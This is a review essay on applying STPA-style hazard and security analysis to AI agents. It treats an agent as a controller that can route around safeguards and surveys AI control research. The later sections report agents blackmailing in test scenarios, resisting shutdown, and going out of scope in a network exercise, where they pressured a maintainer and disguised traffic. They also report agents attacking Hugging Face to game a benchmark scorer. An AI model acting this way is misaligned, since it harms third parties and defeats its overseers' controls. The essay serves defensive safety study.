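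From this they concluded that doing security first reveals more safety risks, but the result they report is narrower. They list four further exchanges that need encryption, such as those between the cameras and the controllers, and say that a breach of any of them could lead to an unsafe command. They don't count the unsafe control actions that each order of work produced. They had also analysed the boat before, and a second analysis would probably have found more in any order. Even so, the 4G link is a useful counterexample to Young and Leveson's advice to leave threats until late. An analyst who finishes her diagram before asking about attackers can't consider hostile causes for a link that isn't on it.

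### Starting from the attacker's aim

Altawairqi and Maarek put intent at the top of the analysis by combining STPA with attack-defence trees, diagrams whose root is the attacker's goal. Below it are the ways to reach that goal, and the analyst marks whether the attacker needs all of them or only one. The analyst can also attach a defence to any step. The upper part of the tree contains only what the attacker wants. In the middle part, the analyst asks how the attacker could achieve each aim by tampering with the controller, actuator, process or sensor in one of STPA's control loops. The lowest part contains the flaws in actual components that the attacker would exploit.

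For the database, the root of the tree might be "destroy the company's customer records". One level down are three branches, each sufficient on its own. The attacker can forge the backup status, plant text in a customer record or overwrite the stored copies. If the company adds a check on the backup status, the analyst attaches it to the first branch and sees that the other two still lead to the root. A list of loss scenarios contains the same three entries but doesn't show that they are alternatives for the same attacker. The tree shows that the attacker can switch routes, but not which one he will take next. To predict that, the analyst would need estimates of his costs and chances of success, as in adversarial risk analysis.

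Altawairqi and Maarek also want the analyst to attach an attacker profile to each attack, so that she can focus on what that kind of person could do. The profiles range from someone who follows published instructions to an expert who builds tools and sells the vulnerabilities he finds. Using profiles saves work but brings back the risk Young and Leveson warned about, that a defender focuses on the wrong attacker. None of the profiles describes an employee who already has the password. Altawairqi and Maarek do say that profiles shouldn't stop anyone from considering a wider range of attackers.

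Their case study is an attack on a German steel mill. The attackers got into the office network with a deceptive email, moved on to the production network and disabled the blast furnace's safety settings, so the furnace could not be stopped properly. The STPA part lists ten unsafe control actions for the furnace's water pump and hot-air valve. One of the resulting safety constraints forbids opening the water valve in the same situation where the table lists not opening it as unsafe. The example illustrates the method but does not test it carefully.

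*A rigorous tool-supported methodology for assuring the security and safety* (Howard, 2019) presents SE-STPA, which adds a separate step for adversaries. The analyst first examines the commands as usual. She then marks the points on the control structure where somebody could manipulate the system, describes the adversaries, and derives further requirements from what each of them could do. Only then does she look for causes. Howard developed the method on two cases. The first, a smart electricity meter, was analysed without a separate step for adversaries, and the lessons learned from it led to models of a fraudulent customer and an insider. The later analysis, of drones, included the step and covered states, activist groups, curious individuals and "unintentional adversaries".

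SE-STPA also requires the analyst to build a model in Event-B, a mathematical notation in which engineers state conditions, called invariants, and prove that no software event in the model can break them. In the adversary step, engineers find events they would not otherwise have thought of, and the proof then covers those too.

### Sorting errors by effect

SAFE (Systematic Analysis of Faults and Errors) takes the opposite approach. In *SAFE and Secure*, Procter, Vasserman and Hatcliff (2017) combine a model of what an adversary can do with a classification of faults and errors, although engineers usually keep the two separate. They link them by considering only the immediate effect on a component, so an analyst can describe that effect without saying what caused it.

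The database agent can illustrate the principle, using classes of effects invented for this example. The agent depends on a message about last night's backup. That message can be missing, late, wrong, or sent by something other than the backup job. A cut cable, a crashed server and a saboteur can all cause a missing message, so the analyst asks only once, for each effect, whether the agent's response keeps the system out of H-1. She then uses the adversary model to ask which of these effects an attacker could produce. If he can block, delay, change and invent messages, he can produce all four but no others, so her analysis of the agent's responses already covers him.

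Intent helps determine which effects the analyst must take seriously here, but it doesn't affect how she describes them. In the aircraft example, "corrupted" and "tampered" databases would both go in a class for wrong contents. This approach also works better than a catalogue for new attacks, because a new attack often has a familiar effect. An engineer who has made the agent safe against a wrong status doesn't have to revise her work each time someone finds a new way to forge one.

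This approach works best for safeguards that act on the effect, like the permanent store. A date on the status page acts on only one cause, and an analyst who has deliberately set causes aside may not notice that limit. Combinations are also harder, because SAFE sorts effects component by component, while an attacker can choose several at once, such as a false backup status and a delay in the alarm that would have exposed it. The two would rarely coincide by accident. Procter and colleagues want analysts to write down the assumptions that other methods leave implicit, which would help if "these two components don't fail together" is among them. Somebody then has to ask whether an attacker could make that assumption false, as Bandur and colleagues did with the coffee cup.

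### How much the comparisons prove

The people who devised or modified these methods also ran most of the trials, usually on one system. Howard lists industrial case studies, a workshop with experienced practitioners and a direct comparison with other methods as future work, and Yu et al. plan experiments with different groups of analysts. Still, on the battery system, the boat and the aircraft connection, analysts who had explicit prompts about attacks or data found threats that they or a colleague had missed with STPA-Sec alone. This is because an engineer who doesn't know an attack exists is unlikely to write it down. A better experiment would probably show the effect too, though perhaps a smaller one than the aircraft study suggests.

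The studies' scenario counts also don't show whether safeguards based on those scenarios would stop an attacker. They measure only how much an analyst wrote down, and nobody tested the safeguards by attacking the boat, the car key or the aircraft connection.

The comparison with red teams that Young and Leveson announced for spring 2014 could have tested this more directly. A red team is a group hired to attack a system as a real opponent would, so its successful routes provide a standard that the analysts didn't write themselves. The outcome of the comparison is unclear. A good version would assign several engineers to each method, then have them swap methods and analyse another system. Judges who didn't know which method was used would merge duplicate findings. A red team would then attack the design, and the organisers would count how many of its routes were on each method's list. The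 team would also need to attack again after the engineers added their safeguards, because a single round wouldn't show how an attacker adapts to them.

### After the new safeguard

These methods mostly leave out an attacker who responds to the safeguards. Guide words, catalogues and data flow diagrams help the analyst list more routes through the system as it stands, but they don't help her predict how the attacker's choice will change once she has blocked some of those routes. Yu et al. name the lack of any ranking as a limitation of STPA-based methods and suggest adding one from outside, such as the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to grade the severity of flaws. But a fixed score can't reflect how a safeguard's value changes as the other routes close.

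The obvious remedy is to repeat the analysis. Howard makes iteration the last step of SE-STPA, and the drone case ends with a control structure redrawn to include the design changes. Repetition finds some scenarios that a single pass can't, because the safeguards added after the first pass create them. Suppose the company adds a program that checks the backup status before each deletion. On the next pass, the analyst adds the program to the control structure as a controller and asks where it gets its information and who can switch it off. She may find that it reads the same status page as the agent, or that an administrator's account can disable it.

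She will also find the other two routes to H-1 still open, but the steps of the method give her no reason to think they have become more urgent. To see that an attacker may now move to one of them, she also has to ask, on each pass, which route is now easiest for somebody who wants this loss and knows about the new safeguard. She can record the answer in an attack-defence tree, but she still needs some knowledge of the attacker to work it out.

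She can do without that knowledge if she keeps going until no route is left, but that may take a long time because safeguards can open new routes. Suppose there are three routes, each needs one safeguard, and each safeguard opens half a new route on average. The company will then need 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … = 6 safeguards. If each safeguard opens one new route, there will still be three routes after every pass, and the analysis will never end. These figures are invented, but they show one reason to prefer simple safeguards. Unplugging a safety system from the network opens few routes, if any, while adding a program with its own administration page may open several.

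Repeating the analysis also takes time, and an attacker can act before the next scheduled review. The tool that Pereira and colleagues built helps because engineers can reuse the common parts of earlier analyses and concentrate on what has changed, but somebody still has to enter the new commands by hand and keep the links between causes and attacks up to date. A second analysis of the same diagram will also miss the password that was left off it. To find the password, the analyst has to draw the system differently, as Torkildson and colleagues did with the boat, or let somebody attack the system.

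Most of these prompts are also written as if only an enemy would change route, so they won't help an analyst find the agent with the disk-space target. That agent comes closest to Howard's category of unintentional adversaries.

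## AI agents as controllers with goals of their own

The database agent with the disk-space target deletes records to free space, and the company can't restore them. The agent is not an attacker, and nothing in it is broken. An analyst who includes such an agent in an STPA has to decide where its goal belongs in the analysis, and her decision affects what she can learn about a new safeguard.

### Where the goal goes

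Analysts describe every controller in STPA by the same few items. A talk at the STAMP Workshop (2026), a meeting of STPA users, gave an example from a web service. The controller's responsibility is to keep response times within a target. Its control action is to return to the previous version of the software. Its process model contains two beliefs, that the service is returning errors and that the errors are linked to the new version. Its decision rule is to take the control action if both are true.

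A goal belongs in the decision rule, which the STPA Handbook calls the control algorithm. The web service's controller has a goal too, but somebody has already turned it into a single fixed response. A goal-directed agent works out for itself which command would serve the goal. Let b stand for the controller's beliefs and A for the set of commands it can get carried out. The two kinds of rule are then:

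- Fixed rule: c = r(b). The beliefs alone determine the command c.
- Goal-directed rule: c is the command a in A with the highest V(a, b), where V measures how well a command serves the goal if the beliefs are true.

When a safeguard removes a command from A, a controller with a fixed rule keeps issuing that command and the safeguard keeps blocking it, whereas a goal-directed controller switches to the next-best command.

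In the fourth step of STPA, an analyst would probably write that the agent deletes the 800 records because its rule puts disk space ahead of the backup. This is correct, and it suggests the sensible repair of making the database refuse any deletion without a current backup. But the entry describes only what the rule leads the agent to do with the commands available today. Once the company makes the repair, the entry is out of date, and the analyst can't tell from it what the agent will do instead.

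Suppose the agent takes the fastest way to reach its target, and these are its options. The times are invented.

| Way to free the disk space | Time | Effect on the data |
|---|---|---|
| Delete 800 records now | 5 minutes | The company can't restore them |
| Blank out the notes in 5,000 records | 40 minutes | The company loses the notes |
| Wait for tonight's backup, then delete | 14 hours | None that the company can't undo |
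| Ask the engineer to rent more disk space | 1 day | None |

Before the repair, the agent deletes the records. Afterwards, it blanks out the notes instead, because the check covers only deletions. If the engineer also blocked blanking out the notes, the agent would wait for the backup. Alternatively, she could give the agent a new command that immediately starts a backup, which takes 30 minutes. Backing up and then deleting would take 35 minutes, which is faster than blanking out the notes, so the agent would choose the safe method without a second check.

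The new command would not stop an attacker who wants to destroy the records. When a safeguard blocks him, he looks for another way to cause the loss, whereas a blocked agent looks for another way to free space. That may or may not cause a loss, depending partly on which options the company has made easy. An analyst who records the agent's goal as a fixed flaw misses both the danger that the agent will move to the notes and the chance to steer it towards the backup.

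The agent also takes commands from others. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) describes a control structure for an AI laboratory in which a coding agent sits below a software engineer and a safety oversight team, and above the company's code. The engineer can instruct the agent, change its permissions or stop it. The oversight team can also stop it, or replace its output with that of a more trusted model. Of the 22 unsafe control actions in the paper's table, people are responsible for 16, for example when the engineer leaves the agent with permissions that its task doesn't need.

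The same goal can therefore appear in two places in the analysis. It is part of the decision rule when the agent is the controller, and it affects how the controlled process responds when the engineer is the controller. The formal version of the fourth step has a class of scenarios for commands that arrive safely but don't have the expected effect, perhaps because of a disturbance. This class includes both an aircraft pushed off course by the wind and an agent that has found another way to finish its task.

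### How the agent differs from an outside attacker

An outside attacker starts with no authority and has to get some, for instance by stealing a password. Each attempt gives the company a chance to notice the attack. The database agent has been allowed to delete records since its first day, so a harmful deletion looks like ordinary work in the logs. But the company chose that authority and can reduce it, whereas it can't reduce an attacker's skills. The first hazard on Carlucci and colleagues' list is an agent with more permissions than its task requires. Removing the extra permissions helps regardless of what the agent is trying to do.

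The agent is also inside the control structure, and other people's information passes through it. The engineer learns from the agent's reports which records it selected and why. An attacker would have to forge such a report, but the agent writes it as part of its job. Carlucci and colleagues describe a slow form of this problem, in which a company merges a coding agent's code, tests and explanations, and people later judge new work against them. If the agent has a systematic bias, the tests that should reveal the bias will gradually share it, even if nobody intends this.

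Unlike insiders, attackers usually have to discover the safeguards. In the public documents that Carlucci and colleagues collected, AI companies acknowledge that their internal coding agents can read the documentation and code of the agents' own safeguards, although the companies don't tell the model about known gaps in the monitoring. The database agent learns about its safeguards as it works. If the database rejects a deletion with a message that the last backup is too old, the agent learns which rule blocked it. An STPA analyst would want that message, because controllers need accurate feedback, but it also helps the agent choose another way to free the space.

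Companies can run many copies of one agent, and copies tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose an agent checks 10,000 records for duplicates and wrongly marks 100 for deletion. A reviewer that misses one in 100 of those errors lets one wrong deletion through. If the reviewer is a copy of the agent and repeats 80% of its errors, 80 get through. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites a call for ways to detect such correlated failures across agents.

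Copies can also do harm together that none would do alone. Suppose two of them are cleaning the database, and one customer has two entries. If each copy deletes a different entry as a duplicate, the customer has no entry left, whereas either copy working alone would have left one. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) makes the general point that a system can be unsafe even if every agent in it is safe.

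An analyst can often guess an attacker's goal from what the attacker stands to gain, but an agent's goal comes from training, and even its developer may not know what it is. Barrett and colleagues describe a case in which the people in charge believe an AI system has learned to pursue X, when training rewarded something slightly different and testing didn't reveal the difference. For example, the database agent's developer might have wanted tidy records but rewarded the number of duplicates removed. In a test database full of real duplicates, both goals lead to the same behaviour.

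The company's main advantage over someone who faces an attacker is that it can test the agent. The engineer can run the agent on a copy of the database, add a safeguard, reset everything and run it again. This lets her measure how likely the agent is to take a given action when a given safeguard is in place. In adversarial risk analysis, experts have to estimate the equivalent quantity, p(a | d), which is the probability of attack *a* given defence *d*.

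If none of 300 test runs ends in a harmful deletion, the true rate could still be about 1% (at 95% confidence, the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs). At 1,000 jobs a day, that would mean about ten harmful deletions a day. This estimate assumes that the agent behaves the same way in use as in testing. Barrett and colleagues list scenarios in which it doesn't, either because conditions have changed or because the agent can detect that it is being tested.

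### An agent that may not be trustworthy

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) analyses an AI agent that runs experiments on confidential code inside an AI company. Nobody knows whether the agent is trustworthy. The loss examined is the theft or leak of the company's intellectual property. The scenario comes from research on "AI control", which means safeguards designed to prevent harm even if the AI system is trying to deceive the people in charge.

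His analysis starts from 18 hazards taken from a threat model he assumes already exists. The four hazards he prints all describe something the agent does, such as sending sensitive data outside the company. An employee could cause the same loss by emailing confidential code to the wrong address, but that wouldn't fit any of the four. An intent-agnostic hazard would be that the code is outside the company's control, however it got there. Intent therefore enters the analysis as an input in the first step, so STPA doesn't identify it.

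Mylius also leaves out the period before deployment, when one team designs attacks on the safeguards and another improves them. Those teams would have to find out how an agent might respond to the safeguards if it were working against them, so questions about the adversary are mostly settled before Mylius's analysis begins.

STPA contributes most to the findings about the organisation and the design. In one loss scenario, the safeguards team detects an attempt to send code outside but delays the shutdown because of competitive pressure to finish important research. The team thinks extra monitoring will be enough, and the security staff lack the authority to insist on a shutdown. In another, a program orders the agent's memory wiped between tasks, but a bug prevents the wipe and nobody notices because nothing checks the result. The company should fix both problems whatever the agent wants,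 and someone who thought only about the agent's motives would probably have missed them.

Mylius concludes that STPA can identify causes that less structured methods may miss. His evidence is fairly thin, since he works through only one hazard and four unsafe control actions, chosen as a cross-section. The published safety argument he uses for comparison was a sketch that didn't aim to be complete. He says other systematic methods might have found the same causes, and recommends a trial on a real system with information from its developers.

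### The goal as somebody else's mistake

Barrett and colleagues drew up a table of prompts that engineers can use in the last steps of STPA. They consider only the case where a person controls a process that contains an AI system, and only while the system is in operation. They say they don't attempt to address alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals people intended.

Goals still come up throughout Barrett and colleagues' list of causes. In the example they use to explain the table, the AI system's goals differ from those its designer intended, and it follows commands only when they don't interfere with its own goals. The paper classifies this as a flaw in the human controller's process model, because she is mistaken about the system's goals.

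This classification is useful because it reminds the engineer that her safeguards rest on a belief about the agent, which she may be able to test. But correcting that belief doesn't change the agent, and if even the developer doesn't know the agent's goal, the engineer's most accurate belief is that she doesn't know it either. She still can't predict from the table what the agent will do after she adds a safeguard.

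Barrett and colleagues defend the use of STPA by comparing AI systems to people. Engineers have long applied STPA to organisations whose members may be deceptive or even malicious, and where a chief executive must control thousands of people who together know far more than she does. Barrett and colleagues concede that AI systems may differ from people in speed, how strongly they optimise and how far deception can scale. The comparison supports using STPA to map who controls whom, but it offers less support for the idea that safeguards designed for staff will work on agents.

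In one of their causes, the AI system detects that a command would break a safety constraint and doesn't carry it out. For example, if the engineer ordered a large deletion without knowing that the backup had failed, a database agent could prevent hazard H-1 by declining the order.

The prompts don't cover AI systems that act as automated controllers, interactions between agents, or people who try to undermine the controls. So they would help analyze the engineer's commands to the database agent, but not the agent's own delete commands. Barrett and colleagues tried them on one imagined case, in which an intelligence agency uses an AI agent to search chat messages for bomb threats.

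### A coding agent studied by three methods

Carlucci and colleagues' analysis is broader than those of Mylius and of Barrett and colleagues. They reconstruct a generic laboratory from public documents and ask how it could lose the ability to constrain, check, reverse or stop a coding agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm. They assume that the laboratory already has monitoring, human code review and limits on the agent's access, and look for risks that remain.

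One of their three methods is STECA, which analysts use to find gaps in an early description of a system. Carlucci and colleagues applied it to the safety policies that AI companies publish. The policies give a named executive the power to allow a new model to be used inside the company before a full audit, but they don't name anyone with the power to restrict its use. Carlucci and colleagues point out that someone may have this power without being named in the public documents.

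The STPA lists eight hazards. A language model generated about 250 loss scenarios, and a second copy of the model grouped them into 35 types. Several types concern delay. For example, the oversight team may stop the agent too late because the warning is stuck in a queue or the organisation takes too long to decide. The public documents suggest that about 30 minutes pass between the end of an interaction and human review. An agent that issued a command every ten seconds would issue another 180 commands in that time.

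The third method, FRAM (Functional Resonance Analysis Method), deals with harm that arises when nothing fails but ordinary variations add up. For example, laboratory staff grant a few more exceptions to the agent's permissions each month. They also remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and keep the same review requirements while the agent writes more and more code. Each decision is reasonable but weakens a control, so a problem that gets past one control is more likely to get past the rest.

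Carlucci and colleagues warn that FRAM assumes people and systems are doing their best, and that "deliberate optimisation against the controls" would violate this. None of their four patterns requires an agent with a strategy. The warning is important because they had rejected another method, HAZOP, partly for assuming clear design intent rather than adversarial dynamics.

They don't give the same warning about STPA, and it isn't needed for listing scenarios, because STPA doesn't require anyone to do their best. Their 35 types include fabricated feedback and a process that reacts to a stop order before the order takes effect. Two other types come close to describing a goal. In one, training has made finishing the task more important to the agent than obeying a stop signal. The other covers route substitution, where an agent blocked by a restriction finds a different path that may defeat built-in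 safety controls.

In the table, the analysts link this second type to only two of the 22 unsafe control actions, one in which the engineer changes permissions that were already appropriate and one in which the agent fails to run commands that its task needs. They don't link it to any case in which the engineer restricts the agent correctly or stops it on time. But an agent that looks for a different path when a restriction is unnecessary may do the same when the restriction is right, and the case of a correct restriction matters most to an engineer choosing a safeguard.

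STPA doesn't contain FRAM's assumption, but engineers can easily introduce it when they use the results. An engineer who ticks off each scenario as she prevents it is assuming that the others stay the same. That is false for a goal-directed agent, as it is for an adaptive attacker, even if the agent's only goal is to finish its work.

Carlucci and colleagues call their analysis exploratory. Other analysts might draw a different control structure, and only the companies have the data to confirm whether the scenarios occur. The researchers also decline to rank the hazards, because public information gives no sound basis for estimating how likely each one is.

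*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies ordinary STPA to software in which a language model helps with hazard analysis. It treats the model as one controller alongside validation software and an on-call engineer. The resulting list of hazards includes both a report that goes out with unresolved errors, which could easily be an oversight, and a system description that somebody has altered to steer the analysis, which is an attack.

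*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), published a month later, discusses STPA for algorithms used by local governments. Its example of a loss is a municipality wrongly denying somebody welfare benefits. When an official overrules such an algorithm, it doesn't normally look for another way to deny the benefit, so an analyst can treat its decision rule as fixed without missing much.

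### Attacker, design flaw or both

How to model a goal-directed agent is still an open question. AI control researchers treat it as an attacker in the worst case, with good reason, since its goal may be unknown. A safeguard that would stop an agent from destroying the records on purpose will also stop one that is only trying to free disk space, provided both can issue the same commands. A safety argument based on what the agent can do also holds up better when the model changes than one based on its goal. Carlucci and colleagues note that an upgrade can change an agent's behaviour overnight while the monitoring is still adjusted to the old model. The company would have to reassess the new model's capabilities, but not its goals.

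This approach is difficult to carry out. According to Carlucci and colleagues, published security plans are meant to stop unsophisticated insiders and outsiders who don't work for a state. A capable agent that has read its safeguards' code is closer to a sophisticated insider, which those plans aren't meant to stop. Mylius cites the researcher Ryan Greenblatt's argument that AI companies are unlikely to produce high-assurance safety cases, partly because adequate security is so hard to achieve.

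Treating the agent as an attacker also throws away useful information. The engineer would disregard an attacker's report that the backup has failed, but the agent's report may be the company's earliest warning. The engineer would also see no value in the quick backup command because it doesn't stop an attacker, even though it would keep the agent with the disk-space target from doing harm.

The alternative is to treat the goal as one more design flaw and prevent the unsafe command whatever causes it. Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) make the best case for this in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*. Their example is an agent that resolves calendar conflicts and can list events, change them and send email. A user books a medical appointment at the same time as a meeting, and the agent moves the meeting but reveals the nature of the appointment in its email to colleagues.

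Doshi and colleagues adapt the early steps of STPA. They list what the people affected value, such as privacy, turn each value into a loss, and derive requirements from the losses. These requirements become rules that a program separate from the agent would check before every action. One rule forbids emails that contain information private to anyone other than the recipient. A rule can forbid an action, require it, allow it without asking the user, or require the user to confirm it. An automated check of a formal model of the system found leaks without the rules and none with them. The check covered only the given tools and limited-length sequences of actions.

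The rules don't mention the agent's goal, so they work equally well against an error and an attack, which makes them close to constraints that hold no matter who acts. Doshi and colleagues accept that the agent will have less freedom. They also limit the approach to agents with narrow tasks, because they think precise requirements are too difficult to state for a general-purpose agent. The checks depend on accurate labels for which information is private, and Doshi and colleagues had yet to build the program that would enforce them.

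A narrow rule can still leave the agent another way to the same result. The calendar agent could put the reason for the change in the meeting description, where colleagues would read it without receiving an email. It might do this by accident or because the rule had blocked the email. An analyst who treats the goal as a flaw has to think of the meeting description in advance, because her entry for the email wouldn't lead her to it.

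Incident reports give some support to concentrating on the boundary. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, audited 22 reports of incidents involving AI agents and found that in 20 of them the environment allowed the agent to have an effect outside its approved scope. A stricter boundary might have prevented many of these. But the figure is high partly because agents stopped by a boundary seldom cause anything worth reporting. Bouke also attributes the losses to persistent behaviour by the agents combined with permissive surroundings, so the boundary is only part of the explanation.

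The remaining option is to run both analyses. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026), a survey of how people validate AI agents, counted 61 papers on safety. Of these, 23 dealt with functional safety, which includes hazard analysis, and 29 with attacks, while only nine covered both. The survey warns that "coverage in one is not coverage in the other", because the two fields use different threat models, arguments and methods. For example, engineers may design an agent to stop safely when something goes wrong, but this helps against an attack only if the stop still works while the attacker feeds the agent hostile text.

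Running both takes more time and two kinds of expertise, and the results can conflict. Carlucci and colleagues want companies to disclose how much of their agents' activity they monitor and how quickly they respond to alerts, so that outsiders can see whether the controls are weakening. The same figures could show an attacker where the controls are weak. The researchers suggest publishing summaries and giving the full data only to an auditor, which is sensible but means fewer people can check the data.

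The second analysis also has to cover two kinds of opponent. Once the database refuses deletions without a current backup, somebody who wants to destroy the records will probably try to get the password for the backups. The agent with the disk-space target will start deleting the customers' notes instead, because deleting backups frees no space on the live disk. If the company can afford only one more safeguard this year, it should take into account that protecting the password will not protect the notes from the agent.

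## Do AI agents behave like faults or like attackers?

The agent that starts blanking out customers' notes once the company blocks its deletions is a made-up example, but researchers can test whether real agents behave this way. They can change an agent's goal while keeping its access the same. If the agent behaves like a faulty part, it should act unsafely about as often as before. They can also keep the goal the same and block one route to it, to see whether the agent switches to another route, as an adaptive attacker would.

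Almost no published tests are this clean. Much of the evidence from 2026 comes from routine evaluations that went wrong, in which nobody had planned a comparison.

### Changing the goal or the instructions

For *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic gave language models considerable autonomy in invented scenarios and obstructed their goals. Models from every major developer in the test were sometimes willing to do harm, such as blackmail or corporate espionage. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints passages in which Anthropic attributes this to "deliberate strategic reasoning" rather than confusion or error. In STPA's terms, the process model was accurate and the decision rule produced the unsafe command, as with the database agent that has a disk-space target. Anthropic knew of no such case in actual use at the time.

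A forum post, *AI self preservation is probably due to instruction*, notes that in these experiments the threat of replacement alone sometimes made a model resort to blackmail, which hinted at an instinct for self-preservation. It also notes that explicit safety warnings in the prompt didn't end the behaviour.

In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda found a more ordinary explanation for a related behaviour, in which models sometimes resisted being shut down during a test by Palisade Research. They read Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning and concluded that the model was trying to finish what it took to be its main job. When they added to the prompt that allowing the shutdown took priority, it stopped resisting. Palisade's researchers agree that unfinished work largely explains the behaviour, but they say the same instruction didn't eliminate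 the resistance in their own trials.

*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports more than 100,000 such trials with thirteen models. The results varied a lot between models, and they also depended on how strong and clear the instruction was and where it appeared. Models were less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, where developers put an agent's standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. This is a problem for a company that puts its safety rules in the system prompt.

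In the shutdown tests, the models resisted shutdown less often when their instructions were rewritten, even though their access stayed the same. Rewriting instructions wouldn't make a disk with a worn bearing fail less often. Whether or not the models were acting out of self-preservation, their unsafe actions therefore depended on which instruction took priority in the decision rule, and a fixed failure rate would describe them badly.

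The argument does affect how the engineer fixes the agent. Suppose the database agent is halfway through a delete job when the engineer tells it to stop, and it carries on. If it resists only when a job is unfinished, adding a sentence about priorities to its instructions may be enough. If it also resists being switched off when it has nothing to do, the sentence won't help. Rajamanoharan and Nanda's result supports the first possibility for one model in one environment. Anthropic's result with the warnings is a reason not to rely on the sentence alone.

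### Seven models with internet access

*Incident Report* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes 122 runs of a test in which agents had to find their way through a simulated network. AISI had switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks and allowed internet access so that the agents could download tools. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

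AISI tested seven models, and they used their access very differently. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs (3%), and the other five models took none in 44 runs combined. The nine Mythos 5 runs weren't independent. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent, and later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind. The comparison shows that access alone doesn't determine the behaviour, but it doesn't isolate the effect of a goal, because the models also differ in skill.

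The agent in the most serious case adapted to the safeguards it met. When somebody publicly questioned its code, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. It also disguised the origin of its traffic to get around the site's restrictions. An observer who saw only these actions would have called it an attacker, although it was trying to solve the exercise and made no attempt to break into AISI's own systems. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), Schneier calls such conduct "genie behavior", presumably after the genie who grants a wish in a way nobody wanted.

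AISI attributes the behaviour to both the agent's persistence and ordinary mistakes in the set-up. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task without going beyond the intended scope. This may have pushed agents towards other routes, but it can't be the whole cause, because in some runs an agent behaved this way with all the instructions it needed. OpenAI notes in its own account that the prompt listed the networks agents could attack and several systems that were out of bounds, but didn't specify how agents could use the internet. An ordinary STPA could have found that gap in the command.

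AISI also can't say how far the agent recognised that the people it contacted were real, according to a passage from the technical paper quoted on Willison's weblog. If the agent took them for part of the simulation, it had a false process model, and the case is partly an accident. The evidence so far is mixed.

### Two tests that disagree

Later tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra show how much the results depend on the set-up. OpenAI tested whether models go beyond their assigned scope when given a difficult or impossible task. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports rates of 48.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol without production safeguards and 0.0% for Astra. But Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* says that in AISI's tests, Astra went out of scope in a minority of cases even when the task made its scope explicit. These cases included simulated supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that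 other people will install.

OpenAI may not have compared the two models under the same conditions, because noze mentions the absence of production safeguards only for Sol. But Astra's results in the two tests could both be right. OpenAI modelled its test on one known incident, and a developer who trains a model to avoid a known pattern may leave other routes open. If that happened here, which is unknown, an engineer would learn little about the other routes from a perfect score on the one she tested.

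Asking for approval wasn't a reliable safeguard either. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that, in independent evaluations, Astra sometimes asked for permission, got no approval from a human, and carried on. An engineer who relies on approvals therefore has to make the system wait for the answer. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra is significantly less likely than Sol to take destructive or unauthorised actions in realistic office settings. This is a developer's claim about its own product, but those settings are closer to the database agent's conditions than a hacking exercise is.

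### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that it had trained to be highly persistent. The test was ExploitGym, a benchmark that requires an agent to exploit a specified flaw in a program and bring back a piece of data as proof. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards and intended to isolate the agents from each other and from the internet.

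*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an internal service meant for installing software packages. About 700 of them joined the attack. Two of the investigators work for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and the third for Redwood Research.

The first accounts said that the agents were looking for answers. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they had searched Hugging Face's datasets for solutions that would let them pass the test, and OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) also describes cheating by finding solutions. Wijk and colleagues emphasize the agents' attempts to learn how the scorer worked, which led to the attack on Hugging Face. Within hours of setting up their message board, the agents had worked out how to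 produce the required piece of data for any task, but they didn't rely on this method because they believed that a scoring program would read the record of their work and fail anyone who had obtained the data in the wrong way.

The two motives overlap. Among 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' records. The main motive was classified as the scorer for about 60% of agents and as solutions or records for roughly 30%. An AI system assigned these labels, and the investigators had no time to check them carefully.

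The scorer's check didn't exist, and as far as the investigators know, an agent could have passed by handing in the data. The agents attacked a real company partly to get round this safeguard, which they had only read about in the benchmark's published description. Brown and Cox argued that attackers act on what they know about the defences, but these agents acted on a false belief. To predict an agent's next route, an engineer may therefore need to know which safeguards it believes exist as well as which ones she has built.

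It is also hard to say whose success the agents were pursuing. A reader of Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, an essay by one of the investigators, suggests that each system was just trying very hard to complete its task. That explains much of the record, but some agents risked ruining their own attempts by running experiments to get information for the others. Many of them believed their attempts had already failed and thought they had little to lose. At least one had a very large budget left and hesitated before agreeing. An analyst who assumed every agent wanted only its own passing score would have underestimated how much they would cooperate.

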